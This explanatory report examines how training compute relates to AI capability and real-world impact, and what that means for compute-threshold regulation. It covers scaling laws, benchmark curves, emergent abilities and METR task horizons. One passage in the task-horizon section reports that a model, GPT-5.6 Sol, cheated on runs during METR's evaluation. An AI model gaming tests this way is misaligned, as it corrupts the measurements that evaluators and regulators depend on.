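# Compute Scaling, Real-World Impact and Threshold-Based AI Regulation

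## Training compute, capability and impact: the chain that thresholds rely on

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make an AI model. Since 2023 lawmakers have used it to decide which models need special rules, covering those above a set amount and mostly exempting those below it. This test is inexpensive, but it uses a fact about how a developer built a model to predict what will happen once people use it. How well it predicts this depends partly on whether using ten times the compute makes the practical consequences ten times as large, or more or less than that.

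Tenfold increases in training compute are ordinary. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth in compute per training run at about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes around twenty months.

### Counting the operations

Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, a computer format for numbers with a fractional part. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step on such numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, before anyone uses the model. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, has a top speed of 312 trillion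 FLOP per second, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by twenty-five zeros) would take about 53,000 of those chips a week at full speed, or about twice as many at half speed, which is more realistic.

That calculation starts from the hardware: number of chips × seconds × top speed × the fraction of top speed achieved. The other common method starts from the model, and it needs only two numbers:

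training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) = 9.96 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 10^25.

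The formula also makes it plain that size and compute are different things. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) works through several small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens behind it, and comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and it comes to 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model took 1.7 times the compute. (The rule suits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. In a "sparse" model only some of them do, and the parameters to count are the active ones.)

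Proposals differ on which operations should count towards the total. The European Commission wants developers to count nearly everything that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples that are later discarded. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of any larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest run. They argue that the known scaling regularities concern pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total when they wrote.

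Whichever convention applies, the Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 might therefore have a true figure of 1.17 × 10^25, which is above a 10^25 threshold. This margin could matter a lot for a model close to the threshold, but it matters very little for the question about tenfold increases. Compute is also much easier to measure than anything later in the chain.

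### From compute to consequences

Training compute has practical consequences only through the capability it gives a model, meaning what the model can do in a test or task under stated conditions. Capability allows the model to complete tasks that somebody wants done, and the completed tasks have an impact in money, time saved, discoveries or harm.

A coding model trained with more compute solves more of the programming problems in a test suite. A company may then use it on its own code, where the jobs are longer and the instructions vaguer, and the model finishes some of the jobs. What the company gains depends on whether those jobs were delaying other work. A thief with access to the same model may try to break into the company's network, and what the thief gains depends on the company's defences.

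Researchers often place loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting data, between compute and capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the relation between compute and loss, which is expressed in formulas called scaling laws, as fairly smooth, and the relation between compute and real-world capability as much less predictable. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect.

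They doubt the last step mainly because harm depends on factors outside the model: how many people want to misuse it and how able they are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an emergency. Two models with the same abilities can have quite different effects if they are released in different years.

### Shapes and elasticities

The relationship between input and output can differ at each step in the chain. A convenient measure of this relationship is elasticity, the percentage change in output when input rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is constant at e, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by 10^e.

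Training cost is proportional to compute, so its elasticity with respect to compute is one. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP.

Returns diminish when the elasticity is below one. With an elasticity of 0.3, multiplying the input by ten roughly doubles the output, and multiplying it by a hundred roughly quadruples it.

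When the elasticity of impact with respect to capability is above one, impact grows proportionally faster than capability. Heim and Koessler expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily. If doubling capability doubled both the number of users and what each user had at stake, the total at stake in a model failure would quadruple, which is an elasticity of two.

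An S-shaped relation rises slowly at first, then faster, then flattens out, so its elasticity changes along the curve. Measures with a ceiling, such as 100 per cent correct, often follow this pattern.

Economists usually assume constant elasticities when they model production. They write output as a product of labour, capital and computing, with each raised to a fixed power between zero and one, and the power is the elasticity. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, checked this against records from five fields and found something flatter. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a fixed *addition* to the result:

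- 242 points of Elo, the rating scale for chess players, in computer chess, and 246 in Go
- about a third of a degree of accuracy in weather forecasts three days ahead
- 6.7 points on a 100-point scale for predicting the shapes of proteins
- 43 percentage points in the share of BP's oil wells that struck oil

The difference from a constant elasticity grows with each tenfold increase. With an elasticity of 0.3, three successive tenfold increases raise a result from 1 to about 2, 4 and then 8, whereas fixed additions of 1 raise it to 2, 3 and then 4.

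These figures concern computing in general, and the chess figures measure the computation a program does while choosing its moves, which is closer to inference compute (the computation used to run a finished model) than to training compute. Programmers also improved their methods over the same decades, so some of the 242 points may be due to them. Better methods probably don't account for most of the gain, since the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had made its own estimate of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. The results from Thompson and colleagues are good evidence that exponential growth in computing can produce only steady progress, but weak evidence about exactly how fast today's AI models improve with compute.

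The chess result also shows that the shape of the relation between compute and performance depends on the unit of measurement. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount in Elo points, about 242. A lead of 400 Elo points equals odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 multiplies a program's odds against a given opponent by about four. Measured in odds, the relation has a constant elasticity of about 0.6. Measured as the program's expected share of game points against a fixed opponent, it is an S-curve. A program that starts 484 Elo points behind can expect a share of about 6 per cent, and successive tenfold increases in compute raise that to 20, 50, 80 and 94 per cent. Any claim about how much ten times the compute improves a program therefore needs to specify the measure, and tests rarely report the one that matters for policy.

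Ceilings also limit how far a trend can continue. BP's drilling success rate can't keep rising by 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing for more than two or three steps, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. The same capability can also achieve less as conditions change. With computing held constant, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier wells ran out.

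### Putting the steps together

When steps follow one another, their elasticities multiply. In a hypothetical chain, capability rises with compute at an elasticity of 0.3, completed tasks rise with capability at 2, and impact rises with completed tasks at 0.8. The elasticity of the whole chain is 0.3 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.48, so ten times the compute gives about three times the impact. If only the middle elasticity changes, from 2 to 4, the product becomes 0.96 and ten times the compute gives about nine times the impact, which is close to proportional.

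Diminishing returns from compute to capability are well documented, but they don't settle how much impact additional compute will have. Impact could rise steeply enough with capability to offset those diminishing returns, or so slowly that it compounds them. The relationship may also differ by type of impact. The same gain in capability might raise a firm's output a little and a criminal's reach a lot, or the reverse.

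### Three kinds of threshold

Rules can attach to different points on the chain. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A *capability threshold* is a level of demonstrated ability above which a rule or safeguard applies. For example, a company might require stronger protection before releasing a model that can give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* is a level of expected harm, stated as probability and severity, that a regulator or company treats as unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

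Thresholds based on measures closer to actual harm fit the purpose of a rule better but are harder to apply. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, because they have to budget for it, but they can test capabilities only once a model exists. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of risk still highly unreliable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that a rule on how to handle training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied.

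Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law sets one at 10^26. Either threshold is adequate if most models that deserve a closer look fall above it and most others fall below, even if it doesn't predict a model's impact exactly.

Sorting models by impact is easier than predicting their impact. If more compute always meant more impact, every model above a compute threshold would have more impact than every model below it, whether the elasticity was 0.1 or 3. The sorting fails when scatter in the relationship leaves a model below the threshold more dangerous than one above it, and scatter builds up along a chain. If three linear steps each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected the two ends, the correlation from end to end would be only about 0.5. One critic cited in *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that the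 relation between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute does not even reliably go with more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models may be harmless and some low-compute models dangerous, but they still think compute is the best first filter available, provided that closer tests decide what happens next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is less favorable to compute thresholds but reaches a similar conclusion, that if governments use them at all, they are probably best used as a cheap first screen.

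The shape of the relationship between compute and impact still matters for where a threshold should sit and how heavy the duties attached to it should be. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP separates a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP from one trained with four times as much. If the elasticity of impact with respect to compute is 0.3, the larger model has about one and a half times the impact of the smaller, and a law that puts heavy duties on one and none on the other treats similar models very differently. If the elasticity is 1.5, the larger model has eight times the impact, and the case for treating the two differently is much stronger.

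## How capability rises with training compute

The fall in loss is the best-measured step from compute to capability. Test scores change less regularly with compute, and researchers still disagree about whether scores for some abilities rise smoothly.

### The scaling law for loss

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next and ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The usual scaling law relates loss to training compute like this:

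L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error. The constant A sets its size, and α (alpha) sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Its elasticity with respect to compute is constant at −α.

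In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found a power law of this type. Their exponent for compute was about 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. Their formula set no minimum loss above zero, although they expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor and split the reducible error in two. One part comes from having too few parameters (N) and the other from having too few training tokens (D). Fitting more than 400 training runs gave them:

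L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in about equal proportion, and they tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. When a developer splits the budget in the best way, both parts of the reducible error shrink at the same rate, and the two exponents combine into a single one for compute:

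α = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, a cut of about 30 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute, and halving it again takes a further 90-fold increase. With compute per training run growing fourfold a year, each halving would take a little over three years.

Total loss falls by a much smaller percentage than reducible loss because it includes a floor that more compute cannot lower. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would bring the reducible part down to about 0.17 and the total to about 1.86, a 4 per cent drop in the total. Nobody can tell from either drop what new things the better model can do.

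These numbers are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had worsened the fit. The corrected exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, which combine to about 0.178 for compute. With these values, ten times the compute cuts reducible error by 34 per cent, and halving that error takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. The corrected floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two fits use largely the same experiments but differ by almost a factor of two in the compute needed to halve reducible error, though both show steeply diminishing returns.

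Extrapolation is a bigger worry for compute thresholds, because a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 17 times the compute used to train Chinchilla (about 6 × 10^23 FLOP). Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their own data, so that small and large models pointed to different trends. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a direct test, in which researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, with slopes that can differ from one regime to another. That seems right, since the power law is a good guide to the next tenfold increase in compute but not to the next thousandfold increase.

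### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and the score is usually the percentage a model answers correctly. These scores usually form an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, as is typical of measures with a ceiling.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive the shape from the scaling law. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the reducible error per token is r, the model gets any one token right with a probability of about e^(−r). Treating the tokens as independent, it gets all of them right with a probability of e^(−rT). Putting the scaling law in place of r gives:

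accuracy ≈ e^(−T × A × C^(−α))

The share of correct answers follows a Gompertz curve, a slightly lopsided S, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If α is 0.154, a model that starts at about 1 per cent correct would reach 3, 9, 18, 30, 43, 55, 66, 75 and 81 per cent with successive tenfold increases in compute. The gains are small at first because the model still gets at least one token wrong in nearly every answer, and they shrink again later because few wrong answers remain. When accuracy is high, the share of wrong answers is close to r × T, so halving it takes the same 90-fold increase in compute as halving the reducible error.

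This derivation explains the shape of the curve better than how fast scores rise. The curve gains at most about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, but scores on real benchmarks have risen faster. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent with about 60 times as much compute. Multiple-choice questions don't fit the derivation neatly, and the error on the few tokens that determine an exam answer probably falls faster than the error on average text.

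The steepness of the S-curve also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a short range of ability, whereas a wide spread of difficulty makes the rise more gradual. Guessing raises the bottom of the curve to 25 per cent when each question has four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep the top below 100 per cent, even for a perfect model.

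### One index from many benchmarks

Because of the flat ends, any single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They give each model a capability, each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and assume that:

score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

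Here σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

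Ho and colleagues did not use training compute in the fit. When they later plotted capability against the logarithm of compute, they got roughly a straight line. This is a real finding but not a completely independent one, since they chose an S-curve partly because earlier work had shown that scores follow one as compute grows.

Developers were improving their methods over the same years, so measuring the slope required models that differed in little besides compute. The estimate comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168 index units for each unit of ln(C), or about 0.39 units for a tenfold increase in compute. The families ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 units per tenfold increase. At the average slope, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through compute alone would take about 500 times as much compute. It would take about 190 times as much at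 the steepest family's slope and more than 6,000 times as much at the shallowest family's. Twelve models from one company are limited evidence for such an important estimate.

Whether this straight line amounts to diminishing returns depends on the unit, as with chess ratings. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, adding 0.39 to a model's capability multiplies its odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, wherever it started. Each 1 per cent increase in compute therefore raises the odds by about 0.17 per cent. In percentage points, the same 0.39 gain in capability raises a score of 50 per cent by about 10 points, but a score of 95 per cent by only about 1.5. On a benchmark with a steepness of 5, it would raise a score of 50 per cent by about 37 points.

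Epoch AI, the research group where several of the paper's authors work, publishes a version rescaled to larger numbers, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this index rises by about 6.5 points per unit of ln(C), or roughly 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. They describe the relation as close to log-linear across many orders of magnitude, with no clear bend. They also warn that there is little public data on the training compute of models since 2024, so the line is least certain for the models that thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 are meant to cover.

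The index predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, but its errors follow patterns that a single number can't capture. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their index values implied on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Two models with equal index values could therefore differ a lot in one dangerous skill. The index is still more useful as a general measure than any one benchmark, and it rises with the logarithm of task horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

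### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some benchmark curves looked more like a step than an S. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed close to chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above it.

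| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The largest GPT-3 model failed the word-meaning test, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and about eight times the compute. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, a developer could test one model, find none, and then be surprised to find them in the next model.

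Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the steps came from how researchers had scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explained that under exact-match scoring a slip in one digit counts as badly as a wildly wrong answer, so small models get no credit for improving.

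Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in several ways. When they rescored the arithmetic answers of four GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jump in performance became a gradual rise. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models' accuracy, which had appeared to be zero, was above chance but too low for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics, out of 39 in use, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed cases of emergence. Finally, they produced a "sudden" ability in a small image model just by choosing a strict enough way to score its pictures.

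Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving while the headline score stayed flat. But they noted that this didn't let them predict where the score would start to rise, and that many of the steps occurred on classification tasks, where a model only picks an option and can't fail by getting one digit of a long answer wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that picking an option is also scored all-or-nothing, because the score changes only when the right option becomes the most probable one. When they rescored some of these tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the steps disappeared.

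*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes that choice of measure. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, where lower is better, although neither model's answers depend on the question. A smooth curve can therefore come from a model becoming less overconfident without learning anything about the subject. The paper argues that a suitable measure has to capture whether the model can tell right options from wrong ones, and that some abrupt jumps remain on such measures, including continuous ones.

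An average score can also stay flat while performance on the underlying questions changes. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and found that, as models scaled, performance on hard questions fell and then recovered, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped, and then rose steadily. The two patterns cancelled out for a while, keeping the overall score flat, and it rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again. On this account, the sharp rise is real but may be predictable, and Wu and Lo used the pattern to build a method for forecasting the scale at which it begins.

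*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in a training run. These measures have no pass mark, so the scoring can't have created the change. The models were small, however, and an abrupt change during one run doesn't show that abilities jump between one model and a larger one. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not others, and that researchers still can't say in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal workings.

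Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the original examples, but their broader suggestion that sudden abilities may be just an artefact of measurement now looks too strong.

Whether a sharp rise comes from the model or the metric may not matter much to someone who needs complete success. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program that attacks a computer either works or doesn't. In those cases exact match is the right metric, and the sharp rise it shows is a real rise in usefulness, even if the model's underlying skill improved gradually. Wei and colleagues are still right that a modest increase in compute can turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does. Schaeffer and colleagues are also right that a tester who gives partial credit and asks enough questions should usually see warning signs. An ability with a success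 rate of one in a thousand will usually not show up in a test of a hundred questions, but it could be valuable to a user who can try ten thousand times and recognise a success.

The steps also don't give lawmakers a natural place to set a compute threshold. On the same arithmetic test, GPT-3's scores began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and those of Google's LaMDA at about 10^23, five times as much. Wei and colleagues cautioned that better data could move these points.

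### A ceiling on the test or a limit on ability?

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) offers a more pessimistic reading of the S-curve, arguing that the gains from scaling are nearly exhausted. Shukla used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and drew an S-curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. The curve reaches 90 per cent at about 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95. From its upper end, he concluded that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one to two percentage points, and that scale alone is no longer a path to human-level general intelligence. He expects further progress to come from other sources, such as better designs and letting models reason for longer.

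Shukla's calculation mistakenly uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is about 0.154. With 0.34, ten times the compute would remove 54 per cent of the reducible error instead of 30, so a curve built on it will tend to reach its ceiling too soon.

The larger problem is that scores on MMLU-Pro can't exceed 100 per cent, and any S-curve that rises towards a maximum has to flatten, whether or not the models' progress is slowing. A gain of one to two points per tenfold increase in compute is about what steady progress would produce near the top of a test. If ten times the compute always removes 30 per cent of a model's errors, a model scoring 50 per cent gains 15 points, one scoring 90 per cent gains 3, and one scoring 95 per cent gains 1.5.

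Ability can keep rising after scores on a test reach their ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so chess programs' win rate against humans has had no room to rise for years. The best programs still kept improving when measured against other programs. Easy language benchmarks have the same limitation. Ho and colleagues expect OpenAI's o1 and o3 both to get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, but harder tests separate them clearly, with o1 at 2.28 on the index and o3 at 2.51.

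If models were nearing a real limit on ability, their scores would flatten on new and harder tests too, and the results of 2026 don't look like that. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still found no clear bend in the relation between capability and compute. They also cite results that Anthropic and OpenAI published that year on AI research tasks. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but rarely solved complex debugging problems, so there was plenty of room left to improve on the harder tests. A model's MMLU-Pro score would reveal little of this.

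Shukla's narrower claim, that *scale alone* now brings smaller gains, is harder to test because developers have added compute and improved their methods at the same time, including by training models to reason. The gains of 2026 therefore can't all be attributed to training compute. The Llama families offer a cleaner comparison, but they are older and few. The evidence is enough to reject a wall, meaning a general limit on what models can do, but not to show that the slope of 0.39 index units per tenfold increase in compute still holds above 10^26 FLOP.

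Mistaking a benchmark's ceiling for a limit on capability can also mislead people about the gap between large and small models. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a measure has an upper bound and never falls as compute rises, two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates will end up with almost the same score, however far apart their compute is. On a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, as the capability index does, the gap between them keeps widening. A regulator who compared a 10^25 model with a 10^26 model on a nearly saturated benchmark might see a difference of a point or two and conclude that the threshold between them was arbitrary. If the two models used similar methods, they would be about 0.39 units apart on the index, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

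## From fewer errors to longer tasks

Most benchmark questions need one answer, but repairing a large program or breaking into a company's network takes a long series of actions. One bad mistake can waste all of them. Small gains in accuracy can therefore let a model finish much longer jobs.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability ε (epsilon), and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake on one makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of finishing is:

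q = (1 − ε)^n

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of steps that the model can complete with probability q:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε)

For small error rates, ln(1 − ε) is about −ε, so n is about −ln q / ε. At 50 per cent success, n is about 0.69 / ε, so halving the step error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues proposed this mechanism in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026), and Fogelson and colleagues use it to explain why task length can grow exponentially while error rates fall only slowly towards zero.

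| Step error rate | Steps completed at 50 per cent success | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 14 | 0.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 69 | 37 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 138 | 61 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 693 | 90 per cent |

The first model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and fails nearly every 100-step job. The second is only slightly more accurate, at 99 per cent per step, but completes more than a third of these jobs. Someone who tested the models only on 100-step jobs would see an ability appear almost suddenly. The same effect occurs in the five-digit arithmetic example, where there are five chances to make an error instead of a hundred.

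Under the formula, the tasks a model can complete are much shorter when users need high reliability. With a step error rate of 0.1 per cent, a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing 693 steps, an 80 per cent chance of completing 223 and a 99 per cent chance of completing 10.

### Measuring length in human time

Steps are hard to count, because a step could be a token, a command or a whole decision. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes.

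Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR built the version it used through the first half of 2026. It has 228 software tasks, each with instructions and an automatic scorer. METR paid professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure instead. METR then ran each AI model several times on every task and fitted a curve:

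ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a person takes to do the task. The constant a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side equals zero. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's running time, since models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

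By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) puts the doubling time since 2019 at seven months, possibly shortening to four months in 2024.

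The figures for recent models are much less reliable than those for older ones, because the test has too few tasks that are hard enough. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating is a further problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

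The trend over time has held up better than the individual figures. A blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the trend.

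The same multiple of human time can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted the models' successes better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

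### Dependent steps and repaired mistakes

METR runs each task six times. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If independent slips were the only cause of failure, a model would have a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a task close to its horizon, and would pass all six runs only once in 64.

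Many failures must therefore come from something the model can't do at all, such as using an unfamiliar tool, and trying again won't help much with those. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model is equally likely to fail at every two-hour job. It may already do some of them reliably, and those could include a dangerous one.

The fitted curves show the same departure from the formula. If steps were independent and equally difficult, the 50 per cent horizon should be 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon, because ln 0.5 is 3.1 times ln 0.8. METR originally estimated a ratio of about five. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts, as it would if tasks of the same length varied a lot in difficulty, or if longer tasks had fewer pitfalls per hour.

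Models can also notice and repair mistakes. If a model catches a share d of its errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is ε × (1 − d), and its horizon grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − d). A model that gets 1 per cent of steps wrong but repairs nine mistakes in ten can complete about 693 steps with even odds of success, instead of 69. Programming suits this kind of repair because a crash shows that something is wrong. Repair is much harder when a mistake gives no visible sign or cannot be undone, such as making a wrong payment or deleting a file that has no backup.

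Neither objection removes the basic link between fewer errors and longer tasks, but both make it unreliable to calculate a model's horizon from its average error on text. This matters when estimating how much a model's horizon grows with extra training compute.

### How much longer does ten times the compute make a task?

The scaling law for loss gives a low estimate of how much training compute (C) increases task length. If the error rate per step falls as fast as reducible loss, with an exponent of about 0.154, task length rises as C^0.154. Ten times the compute then lets a model complete tasks only 1.4 times as long.

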